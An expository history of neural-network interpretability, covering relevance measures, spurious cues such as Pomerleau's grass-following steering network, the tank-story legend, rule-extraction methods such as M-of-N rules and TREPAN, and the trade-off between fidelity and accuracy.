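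Weights can also be misleading when inputs are correlated. Mozer and Smolensky built a task with four inputs that had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the correct output. The first input was enough to get every answer right. But over 100 training runs, the average weights on the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly following the correlations. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the second input mattered more than a third as much as the first, though the network didn't need it.

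Their alternative was to measure what happens when a unit is missing. The relevance of unit i is

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the network's total error on the training examples. In the four-input task, the first input scored 5.36 and the others scored close to zero. Because running all the examples again for every unit was expensive, Mozer and Smolensky also devised an approximation that came out of a calculation much like backpropagation. They used it to remove the least relevant units one at a time and retrained the network after each removal. They hoped that the remaining "skeleton" would be simple enough to describe in a few rules, an aim that researchers later pursued more directly through rule extraction.

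One of their tests shows that when inputs are correlated, a conclusion may not have a single reason. The task was to tell eastbound from westbound trains in a set of drawings, using seven features, six of which were partly correlated with the direction. A network trained on all seven used nearly all of them. In each of 100 runs, trimming reduced it to two features, but the remaining pair could be either a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. Although either pair is enough to tell the trains apart correctly, neither describes the original network, which had used a mixture of features.

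The relevance scores also depended on how Mozer and Smolensky measured error. In another task, one hidden unit handled a general rule and another handled a single exception. When they added up the absolute differences between actual and desired outputs, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared differences, which networks normally use in training, the exception unit scored slightly higher, 0.033 against 0.029. They considered this ranking wrong and explained that the network learns the exception last, so most of the remaining error comes from the exception. They could recognise the mistake in this network with two hidden units because they already knew what each unit did.

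Medical data contain many correlated inputs. Ohno-Machado and Bialek (1998), in *Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs*, tested whether a neural network's weights could show which ones were important. The data described cells that doctors had drawn from breast lumps with a fine needle. Each case had nine features, such as how uniform the cells were in size, each graded from one to ten. The researchers trained a network with five hidden units on 460 cases and kept 227 for testing. They also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature one coefficient. The two models predicted cancer about equally well, so the researchers expected them to rely on approximately the same features.

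For the network, they used an index available in a neural network program. It divides the sum of one input's squared weights by the sum for all inputs, so the nine features' scores add to one. For the regression, they began with all nine features and repeatedly removed the least significant one, until removing another would have made the model significantly worse.

The two methods gave nearly opposite results. Uniformity of cell size had the highest score in the network, 0.344, but the regression dropped it. Mitoses, a measure of how many cells are dividing, had the lowest score, 0.013, but the largest effect of any feature in the regression. Each extra point on its ten-point scale roughly doubled the odds of cancer. An independent pathologist also considered mitoses particularly important. Ohno-Machado and Bialek concluded that the index did not help explain which variables mattered.

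Correlation between the features is a likely reason for the disagreement. When the researchers tested each feature alone, uniformity of cell size was the strongest predictor and mitoses the weakest, which matches the network's ranking. The regression dropped uniformity of cell size because it added little once the model included the other features, among them uniformity of cell shape. The index may have reflected how informative a feature was alone, while the regression measured what that feature added to the others.

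So the study does not show that the index misdescribed the network, which may have relied on cell size even though another model could do without it. To find out, the researchers would have had to change or remove that input and see how the network's diagnoses changed. The index's variation between training runs is clearer evidence against it. The researchers trained the network 30 times, each time holding back a different part of the training data. On average over these runs, uniformity of cell shape ranked fourth of the nine features, but in the final network it ranked seventh. The top three features and the bottom one kept the same ranks.

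Squaring the weights prevents the cancellation that hid the influence of x1 in network A, but it also discards their signs. Suppose that A's output fired if h1 + h2 > 1.5 instead of h1 − h2 > 0.5. The network would then detect when both inputs are on, which is a different task. Every squared weight would stay the same, so the index would give each input the same score as before.

### The network that followed the grass

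In 1991 a neural network trained to steer a military Humvee picked out a bogus variable. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, began each training trip by driving for a few minutes while a computer recorded the view from a camera and his responses. He then let the network take over. Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reports that when the vehicle came to a bridge, it suddenly swerved to one side, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

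He could not look up the cause in the network, because it had no separate record for roads or bridges, so he tested its responses to many images in the laboratory. Eventually he found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to work out the direction of the road. The bridge had no grassy edges, so the network lost the cue it relied on. Using the grass had presumably worked well on the roads where he trained it.

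Pomerleau's method was a form of sensitivity analysis, and it succeeded, but he was looking for the cause of a failure that had already happened, so he knew what kind of image to investigate. To find it before that trip, he would have had to think of testing a road without grass. Gorman and Sejnowski had met a milder form of the same problem when they first divided their sonar echoes at random into training and test sets. Some divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test echoes came from angles that were rare in the training set.

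Pomerleau was already interested in the inside of networks before the incident. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1989) introduced the subject to readers of the computer magazine *BYTE* in *What's hidden in the hidden units?* Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) later applied sensitivity analysis to the hidden units in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*.

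### The tank story

Writers on neural networks have often preferred a different example. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the researchers' photographs perfectly, including ones kept out of training, but fails on a new set. Somebody then notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

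There is no good evidence that the tank story is true. Gwern collected many versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs, whether they were taken from the ground or the air, and whether the sun was shining on the tanks or on the empty woods. In some versions the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, and in another it separates real tanks from plywood copies.

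The story was in print by 1992, when an article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of artificial intelligence, retold it in a book that year without calling it a legend. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk considered whether the story came from a widely used collection of images, but ruled that out because the 1992 article was too early to have drawn on it.

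A real project resembled the story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports as secret. Neither his recollection nor his 1964 paper with N. C. Randall mentions a failure. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removed differences in absolute brightness, so the network may have been unable to make the mistake in the story.

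The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said in a 2013 email that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and afterwards he suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks that the talk may have been about Kanal's project, and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion gradually turned it into a finding. This guess rests partly on a decades-old memory, but it fits the lack of any record of the failure.

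Pomerleau's case is better evidence than the tank story because a named researcher saw the failure himself and traced it to a specific cause, although this account too is a recollection, from 25 years later. It also supports a more limited conclusion than people often drew from the tank story. Neil Fraser, who retold that story in 1998, wrote that any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons was "virtually impossible to analyze and understand". Pomerleau did find out what his network was relying on, but only through extensive testing.

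The tank story also blurs the difference between opacity and bad training data. Fernando Pereira, who passed the story on in 1994 and asked whether it was folklore, pointed out that bad data would mislead any model trained on it, including a decision tree. A tree trained on those photographs could also have relied on the weather, but if average brightness had been one of its inputs, it might have been a single brightness test, and anyone who read it would have seen the mistake.

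## How did researchers extract rules from trained networks?

Pomerleau found out what his steering network relied on by trying one image after another. Rule extraction aimed to replace this manual testing with a general procedure for producing readable rules or a decision tree from a trained network. It was the first organised response to the complaint that networks' outputs came without explanations. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers that describe 81 distinct methods. They date the first method to 1988 and found many more from the 1990s. By 1996 the subject had its own workshop at NIPS, a major conference on neural networks.

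### Gallant's connectionist expert systems

One of the earliest systems, MACIE, kept the expert system's dialogue with its user but replaced the rules behind it with a neural network. Gallant first presented it in 1985 and described it in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987), and a general article on it followed in 1988. "Connectionist" was a common word for neural networks at the time. His main motive was to avoid having to get rules out of a human specialist, rather than to explain conclusions. That was the slowest and most expensive part of building an expert system, and a network could learn from examples instead.

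Gallant's test case was an imaginary factory that made lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. Eight gauges monitored it, and each was wrong between 5 and 25 per cent of the time. The program had to decide which of eight faults had occurred, if any. His network had eight inputs, nine outputs and no hidden units, and training took about a minute. On test cases that gave extra weight to the serious faults, it chose correctly about 810 times in 1,000, while always giving the most frequent answer would have been correct 513 times.

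MACIE could also reach a conclusion when some readings were missing, and a smaller example of Gallant's shows how. Three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, depend on three readings, V1 to V3, through these weights:

| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

A reading counts as +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and the conclusion with the highest total wins. Suppose the user knows only that V2 is true. The totals so far for G1, G2 and G3 are 1, −3 and 4, so G3 leads G2 by 7. The two missing readings can narrow that gap by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so MACIE rules out G2 without them. It then prompts the user for V3. If V3 is false, G1 drops to −4 and G3 rises to 8, and V1 can no longer change the outcome.

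The facts that settled the question form the rule "if V2 is true and V3 is false, then G3." MACIE justified its conclusions with IF-THEN rules like this one, although Gallant noted that its knowledge base contained none. MYCIN had actually used Rule 037 when it displayed it, whereas the rule about G3 only describes what MACIE's weights do. The description holds without exception, because every case that meets both conditions gets the same answer.

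This was easy because the network had no hidden units, which kept the arithmetic short, but it covered only one case at a time. The lemonade network would diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other gauges fitted the pattern for that fault. An engineer who saw only the rules for individual cases might not discover this until such a case came up.

### How the 1995 survey divided the methods

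By the middle of the 1990s there were enough methods to need sorting. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, compared them by the form of the rules, the quality of the rules, the computing effort, any special training the network needed, and how far the method looked inside the network. Later surveys mostly adopted the last of these distinctions:

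- A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then combines them.
- A pedagogical method ignores the inside of the network and uses only its inputs and outputs.
- An eclectic method examines the inside but produces rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs.

Rule quality included accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if those extracted after retraining the network make the same predictions as the earlier ones.

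Decompositional methods are attractive because finding a rule for one unit is a much smaller problem than finding one for a whole network. But the combined rules are readable only if individual units have functions that people can describe, and most of NETtalk's units had no such function.

### Unit by unit: the search for sufficient inputs

The usual decompositional method treats every unit as either on or off and looks for sets of inputs that guarantee it will be on. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, gives a small example. A unit has five on/off inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it fires if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 9. If x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off, the unit fires whatever the values of x3 and x4, because the sum is already 10 and neither can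 lower it. The rule has to include x5 because turning it on could reduce the sum to 6.

A program can find all such rules by trying single conditions, then pairs, then larger sets, and deleting any rule that a shorter one makes unnecessary. For this unit it finds three:

- If x1 and x2 and x3, the unit fires.
- If x1 and x2 and not x5, the unit fires.
- If x1 and x3 and not x5, the unit fires.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible sets of inputs. Each input is either in a set or not, so n inputs give 2ⁿ sets. Five inputs give 32, twenty give about a million, and forty give about a trillion. Searching for rules about a whole network is harder because each input may have to be on, may have to be off, or may not matter, which gives 3ⁿ possible rules. For a single unit, the sign of the weight shows whether an input helps or hinders, so only two of those options remain for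 each input.

Researchers therefore had to limit the search. Saito and Nakano, who extracted rules from a network for medical diagnosis in 1988, allowed no more than four conditions in a rule. They still got more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). Craven points out that the limit could also lead the program to accept a rule that was false of the network, for example if the correct rule needed three "not" conditions and the program stopped at two.

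### M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik ran their own search of this kind on two networks that analysed DNA, and it produced more than 300 rules for each. They noticed that many of the rules were fragments of a single pattern. The three rules for Craven's unit show the same thing. All of them require x1, and each adds two of the same three conditions, so one rule can replace them:

If x1 is on, and at least 2 of {x2 on, x3 on, x5 off} hold, the unit fires.

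The second part is an M-of-N condition, which is true when at least M of the N items in a list are true. The number of ordinary rules it can replace grows quickly with the length of the list. For example, a rule that requires at least 5 of 10 conditions replaces 252 of them.

The method that Towell and Shavlik built on this observation does not search through all the sets. It sorts each unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size and replaces every weight with its group's average. It then removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit fires, or that never did so on the training examples. Since these changes disturb the network, it retrains the constants while holding the weights fixed. Finally it writes one rule for each unit and tries to get rid of the numbers. For example, a unit might fire when

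5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

Equivalently, the unit fires if at least 2 of {B, C, D, E} are true, or if at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z} are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. When a unit would need more than five such rules, the method leaves the numbers in.

This method works only if the weights fall into groups, and people can read the result only if the units have names. Towell and Shavlik met both conditions by building the initial network from rules that specialists had already written, instead of starting with a random one. The network had a unit for each concept, large weights for the conditions that the rules mentioned, and small weights for everything else. Training then adjusted the weights. As in Shapiro's structured induction, experts supplied the concepts before learning started. The names stayed valid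 only if training did not change what the units stood for, and Towell and Shavlik found that it usually did not.

One of their tests concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the activity of a gene. They took 14 rules from the biological literature and 106 DNA sequences, half of which contained a promoter. The original rules were so strict that they recognised none of them. After training, the network had about 3,000 connections, and the method reduced it to nine rules. One of these describes a region roughly ten positions before the gene begins. A, C, G and T are the four building blocks of DNA, and the rule in full is:

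The region is present if at least two of three conditions hold (C at position −12, A at position −11, T at position −7) and none of the following hold: A or G at −12; C, G or T at −11; C or G at −7.

This rule is short but takes some working out. The second half excludes every letter except A at position −11, and only three combinations of letters pass: C-A-A, C-A-T and T-A-T. Five of the other rules still contained numerical weights. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky", though vastly easier to understand than the network, and said they were not fully satisfied with them. They did learn something about biology from the rules. Training had discarded the original rules about the twist of the DNA molecule, which suggested that those rules mattered less than the literature claimed.

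On new sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than the rules from the ordinary search. On the training examples, they agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time on promoters and 93 per cent on the other DNA problem, compared with 87 and 86 per cent for the rules from the ordinary search. But nearly all of the agreement came from examples that the network had classified correctly. When the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only 10 per cent of the time on promoters and 31 per cent on the other problem.

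Other researchers changed the training so that ordinary networks would resemble rules. Craven describes a 1994 method by Blasig that pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit translated directly into a rule. Mozer and Smolensky, who had hoped to describe their trimmed "skeletons" in a few rules, worked with Clayton McMillan on a network called RuleNet. Duch explains in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that they trained the network, extracted rules from its weights, put the rules back into it and trained it again.

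Craven objected that a specially trained network may learn something different from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network would have been the best model for the task, extracting readable rules from a different network avoids the problem instead of solving it. This objection seems right when the rules are meant to explain an existing network, but it matters less to someone who only wants an accurate and readable model.

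### Proving that a rule holds

In 1995 Sebastian Thrun, at the University of Bonn, published a method for ordinary networks with distributed representations. It also came with a guarantee that the rules were true of the network. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, calls it validity-interval analysis. It checks a proposed rule by assuming that the rule is false and looking for a contradiction:

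1. Give every unit an interval within which its output must lie. The rule's conditions fix the intervals of the inputs. A unit about which nothing is known gets the full range, from 0 to 1.
2. Assume that the network gives the opposite answer, and set the interval of the output unit accordingly.
3. Work forwards through the network. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest weighted sums that the previous layer allows, and narrow the unit's interval to match.
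4. Work backwards. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest outputs that are compatible with the intervals in the next layer, and narrow its interval again.
5. Repeat until nothing changes. If no set of values can satisfy all the intervals, the assumption was impossible and the rule holds for every input it covers. If the intervals settle down without a contradiction, the rule remains unproved, although it may still be true.

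The calculations use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value a sum can take under several limits at once. It applies here because a unit's output always rises with its weighted sum, so a limit on one implies a limit on the other.

The backward step can prove rules that a forward-only test cannot. Take network A from the previous section, where h1 fires if at least one input is on and h2 fires if both are. Change the output so that it fires whenever h1 − h2 exceeds −0.5. The output now always fires, because h2 is never on without h1. A forward-only test cannot confirm this, because it establishes only that each hidden unit can be 0 or 1, which leaves open a difference of −1. The backward step starts by assuming that the output is off, which requires h1 to be off and h2 to be on. For h1 to be off, x1 + x2 must be at most 0.5, and for h2 to be on, it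 must exceed 1.5. No inputs can meet both conditions, which proves that the output always fires.

The method still needs rules to check. In his main experiment, Thrun started from a single input for which the network's answer was known and widened the rule's conditions a little at a time. He kept each wider rule that the analysis could prove.

The experiment used a Mitsubishi robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the angles of the joints. A configuration was safe if it kept the tip from going below the table's surface. One rule began with the joints at 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees. An upper and a lower limit for each joint made ten conditions, and eight of them turned out to be unnecessary. What remained was:

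If joint 2 is at most 90.5 degrees and joint 3 is at most 27.3 degrees, then the configuration is safe.

This rule alone covered 17.1 per cent of all possible configurations. The proof is hard to improve on as a description of the network, but it concerns only the network, so it would not protect the arm if the network had learned the geometry badly.

The full set of rules, for safe and unsafe configurations together, was much less satisfactory:

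| Number of rules | Average share of the input space per rule | Share covered by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The rules became increasingly specific toward the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the tip is near the table and an operator most needs to know what the network will do. Each rule describes a box in the space of joint angles, but the boundary is curved, so no finite number of boxes can match it exactly.

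Thrun acknowledged that the method could be slow, and that it could miss true rules because it analyses each layer of weights separately. He also doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into accurate and compact sets of rules, writing that networks are "their own best description". Thrun had just shown how to prove explanations correct, so this was a considerable concession to the critics. A list of 10,000 proven rules would be reliable but too long to be of use to a reader.

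The robot arm was a hard case for rules of this form, but Thrun reports that the same analysis recovered compact rules on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial benchmarks with simple logical answers. How well rules can describe a network depends partly on what the network has learned. Duch described the method's rules as numerous and too specific, and wondered whether anybody had used the method much.

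### TREPAN: learning a tree from the network's answers

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat extraction as another learning problem, in which a program learns a decision tree from the network's answers instead of the correct ones. Their method neither relies on proof nor looks inside the network. They called the program TREPAN, which stands for "trees parroting networks" and is also a word for boring a hole in a skull.

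An ordinary tree-learning program divides the examples among the branches at every test, so it may have to choose the lowest tests based on only a handful of cases. TREPAN avoids this by creating artificial examples and running them through the network to get their labels. It picks a random value for each feature, following the frequencies in the training data, and makes sure that the example satisfies all the tests leading to the branch in question. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples, real or artificial, before choosing each test. Because it draws each feature separately, some artificial patients may combine findings that no real patient would have.

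TREPAN also grows its tree in an unusual order. Instead of finishing one branch before starting the next, it always extends the branch where it has the most to gain in fidelity. The priority of a branch n is

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree already agrees with the network on those cases. Suppose 40 per cent of cases reach one branch and the tree is right about the network for 90 per cent of them. Its priority is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that only 10 per cent of cases reach, with fidelity of 50 per cent, scores 0.05 and comes first.

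Each test in a TREPAN tree can be an M-of-N condition. TREPAN starts with the best simple test and tries adding further conditions, with or without raising M. A branch stops growing when the network gives the same answer for nearly all the cases that reach it. The user can also limit the size of the whole tree, and so control how much fidelity to give up for a shorter explanation. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 tests. Because TREPAN grows the tree in best-first order, the tests it includes are likely to be the most useful ones.

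They tried TREPAN on data about heart disease (303 patients), promoters (468 DNA sequences), regions of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples) and voting in the US Congress (435 records). For comparison, they ran two programs that learn trees directly from the data: C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, and ID2-of-3, which uses M-of-N tests. They measured all the results on examples not used in training.

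| Data | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those from both other programs on every data set, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. Trees trained to copy the network therefore did better than trees trained on the correct answers, probably because TREPAN could use the network to label as many examples as it needed, while C4.5 had only the original data. The network was still more accurate than TREPAN's tree on every data set.

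The promoter result is weaker than it may look. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 per cent of the sequences, and since a sequence either is a promoter or isn't, exactly one of them was right each time. Their accuracies imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7 per cent of all sequences. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60 per cent of the network's mistakes, much like the M-of-N rules.

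Craven and Shavlik used size to stand for comprehensibility, which they considered difficult to measure. They counted both the tests in each tree and the conditions that those tests contained:

| Data | C4.5 tests | TREPAN tests | C4.5 conditions | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
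| Voting | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN always used fewer but more complicated tests, and it needed fewer conditions overall only on the protein-coding data, where the difference was very large. Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones. That is a modest standard, given what happened when a chess master looked at Quinlan's tree. They also did not ask any doctors or biologists to read the results.

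TREPAN's greatest strength is that it could explain networks whose builders had never planned for it. In his thesis, Craven applied it to two networks he got from other researchers, one that forecast exchange rates and one that controlled elevators. It would work equally well on other opaque models, since it needs only their outputs.

### What the network had to be like

Few of the other methods were as undemanding:

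| Method | Class | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Search for sets of inputs | Decompositional | Hidden and output units that are almost fully on or off |
| M-of-N | Decompositional | The same, plus weights that fall into groups; originally a network built from existing rules |
| Validity-interval analysis | Eclectic | Access to the weights; units whose output varies continuously and always rises with the weighted sum |
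| TREPAN | Pedagogical | None |

Craven saw a trade-off among the methods before TREPAN. Those that worked on the widest range of networks, such as validity-interval analysis, tended to be the worst at handling large problems, while those that handled large problems well relied on assumptions that ordinary networks often broke. One such assumption was that hidden units act as switches, which ignores the information that their intermediate outputs often carry. TREPAN avoided the trade-off by only approximating the network, so nobody could be certain that its tree would be right about a new case.

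### Have the methods carried over to deep networks?

Research on rule extraction declined after the 1990s, perhaps because interest in neural networks also declined, and revived when networks with many layers became successful. The older methods did not transfer easily to these deeper networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed were for networks with no more than three hidden layers.

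Some researchers extended the decompositional approach. DeepRED fits decision trees that predict each unit's output from the layer below, then merges the resulting rules layer by layer until they connect the network's inputs to its answer. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A successor, REM-D, merges the rules as soon as it generates them, and another method, ECLAIRE, was designed to remove the exponential growth. Thrun had already warned in 1995 that approximate methods could accumulate errors in deep networks, since a small error in describing one layer carries over into the description of the next.

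El Mekkaoui and colleagues doubt that explanations should describe single units, because deep networks use distributed representations. They consider pedagogical methods the most suitable for deep networks, and TREPAN's pedagogical approach is still in use. A 2017 method by Frosst and Hinton also trains a tree to copy a network, but it uses the probability the network assigns to each possible answer, not just the network's final answer. These probabilities also indicate which cases were close. Other methods, including the widely used LIME, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case. Some methods change the network's training so that a tree can copy it more easily. Craven's objection applies to these, because they explain a different network from the one people would otherwise have used.

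TREPAN would run on a deep network without changes, since it never looks at the layers. But a tree small enough to read may not be faithful to such a network, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues caution that these copies may be incomplete or inaccurate. The rules can also be meaningless to a reader if they refer to inputs such as the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph, rather than blood pressure or a joint angle. One method that El Mekkaoui and colleagues review builds its tree from features derived from the network's internal activity instead of the raw inputs, but somebody then has to work out what those features mean.

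## How could anyone tell whether an extracted explanation was right?

Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks had no correct explanation to compare the rules with, because nobody knew which rules a network followed. They judged them indirectly, mostly by the four criteria in the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle: fidelity (agreement with the network), accuracy (agreement with the truth), consistency between training sessions, and comprehensibility (measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each). In *Rule Extraction* (2004), Zhou expresses fidelity and accuracy as formulas.

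Let X be the set of test cases. For a case x, let h(x) be the correct answer, N(x) the network's answer and R(x) the rules' answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x in X such that R(x) ≠ N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x in X such that R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Researchers did not always distinguish an explanation's agreement with the network from its agreement with the training data. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) avoids the word "fidelity" because other papers often used it for agreement with the training data. Readers would learn little about the network from a high score of that kind.

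Consistency is a weaker test than it sounds because it compares the rules' answers, not the rules themselves. Two sets of rules that mention entirely different symptoms are consistent if they sort the test patients the same way. Two sets can also be inconsistent even when each describes its own network fairly well. Suppose two training runs produce networks that disagree on 5 cases in 100, and each set of rules disagrees with its own network on 6. The two sets of rules can then disagree with each other on as many as 6 + 5 + 6 = 17 cases. Barakat and Diederich listed all four criteria in a 2005 study but gave no figure for consistency.

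### When the network is wrong

In 2003, Zhou and two colleagues published an extraction algorithm that could run in two configurations. One produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other, rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. In a 2004 paper, Zhou asked which configuration people should prefer.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the network is wrong, because the rules lose accuracy if they copy its answer and fidelity if they give the right one. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When there are more than two possible answers, the rules can also lose both by giving a different wrong answer.

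Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and the rules agree with it in 94. In each of the 6 disagreements, exactly one of them is right. The rules' accuracy therefore depends on where the disagreements fall:

| Where the 6 disagreements fall | Rules' accuracy | Network errors that the rules reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| All on cases the network got right | 84% | 10 of 10 |
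| Half on each kind | 90% | 7 of 10 |
| All on cases the network got wrong | 96% | 4 of 10 |

All three sets of rules have a fidelity of 94 per cent, but the one with 96 per cent accuracy makes only four of the network's ten mistakes. A doctor would learn much less from it about why the network misdiagnosed someone.

Rules can score high on both fidelity and accuracy if the network is good, because rules with perfect fidelity would have the network's own accuracy, here 90 per cent. The dilemma is only that rules can't match the network completely and also be more accurate than it is. Zhou noted that several researchers had found rules more accurate than the network they came from, and warned that raising the fidelity of such rules would probably make them less accurate.

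Barakat and Diederich extracted rules from support vector machines, another kind of opaque model, which separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on certain training cases. They collected those cases, replaced the correct answers with the model's, and trained a decision-tree program on the result. For heart disease, this produced just two rules. On 77 patients not used in training, the model was right 74 per cent of the time and the rules 82.5 per cent. The rules' fidelity to the model was 88 per cent.

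Since the diagnosis was yes or no, these figures show roughly how often the rules or the model was right when they disagreed. They disagreed on 12 per cent of patients. For about 10 per cent of all patients, the rules were right and the model was wrong. The model was wrong on 26 per cent in total, so the rules failed to reproduce about two-fifths of its errors. The rules diagnosed heart disease better than the model did, which made them a worse guide to the model. TREPAN's tree for the promoter data had the same weakness, although it was less accurate than its network.

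### Explaining a network or replacing it

Zhou responded to the dilemma by arguing that researchers had confused two purposes, which the paper calls rule extraction "using" neural networks and rule extraction "for" neural networks.

Someone who extracts rules *using* a network treats the network as a tool for finding good rules. Examples are a biologist who wants to know what distinguishes promoters from other DNA and a hospital that plans to discard the network and diagnose patients with the rules. They don't care whether the rules match the network, so Zhou dropped fidelity and kept the other three criteria.

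For rules meant to explain a particular network, Zhou dropped accuracy as a criterion and kept fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Such rules should reproduce the network's mistakes.

Zhou thought the field's main purpose was to find good rules, and that understanding the network was secondary. Zhou argued that people choose a network because it is more accurate than other methods on their problem, and that they should use another method if it isn't. But the critics were worried about networks that would keep making decisions, so rules that answered their complaint had to describe the network, including its mistakes.

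The two purposes were easy to mix up. Craven defined rule extraction as producing a comprehensible description that closely approximates the network's predictions, which is extraction for a network in Zhou's sense. Yet he gave scientific discovery as one reason for wanting comprehensible models, and he and Shavlik also presented it as a success that TREPAN was more accurate than ordinary tree programs.

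Zhou may have gone too far in calling accuracy useless for understanding a network. Although accuracy is not a goal in that case, comparing the rules' accuracy with the network's shows whether the rules tend to differ from the network where the network is wrong, as in the heart-disease example. A more direct check is to calculate fidelity separately for the cases the network gets wrong, as Towell and Shavlik did with their M-of-N rules.

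### What a fidelity score leaves out

A fidelity score depends on which cases the researcher tests. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, describes an experiment on 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf. One support vector machine learned to recognise articles with a particular emotional tone. The researchers then trained a decision-tree program to reproduce its answers on a set of 120 articles. The resulting rules differed from the model's answers on 1.7 per cent of those same articles. When the researchers repeatedly held back some articles from training and tested the rules on those, the disagreement rose to 13.3 per cent.

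The average fidelity also did not show where the rules failed. Only 8 of the 120 articles were positive examples of the tone, and in the second test the rules misclassified practically all of them but still had a fidelity of 86.7 per cent. A single rule that always answered "no" would have agreed with the model on 112 articles, or 93.3 per cent, and would have explained nothing. The same can happen with a rare disease, where the few positive cases are the ones a doctor most wants explained. Reporting fidelity separately for each answer would reveal this problem, but not a failure on a small group of patients that nobody thought to examine.

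Rules that match the network on every case in a sample may still disagree with it on other cases. If the two disagree on 1 per cent of cases, the chance of drawing 300 random cases without a disagreement is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 matching cases are reasonable evidence that the two disagree on less than 1 per cent of similar cases, but no evidence of how often they disagree at a hospital with a different kind of patient. Artificial cases like TREPAN's do not fully solve this, since they may not resemble real patients.

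It may be better to look for disagreements deliberately. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggests that an extraction program could choose its own test cases, each aimed at the weakest point of its best description so far. Jacobsson worked on networks that process sequences and keep a memory of earlier inputs, but the idea is not limited to them. The explanation is tested like a scientific theory, which people trust more when attempts to refute it fail.

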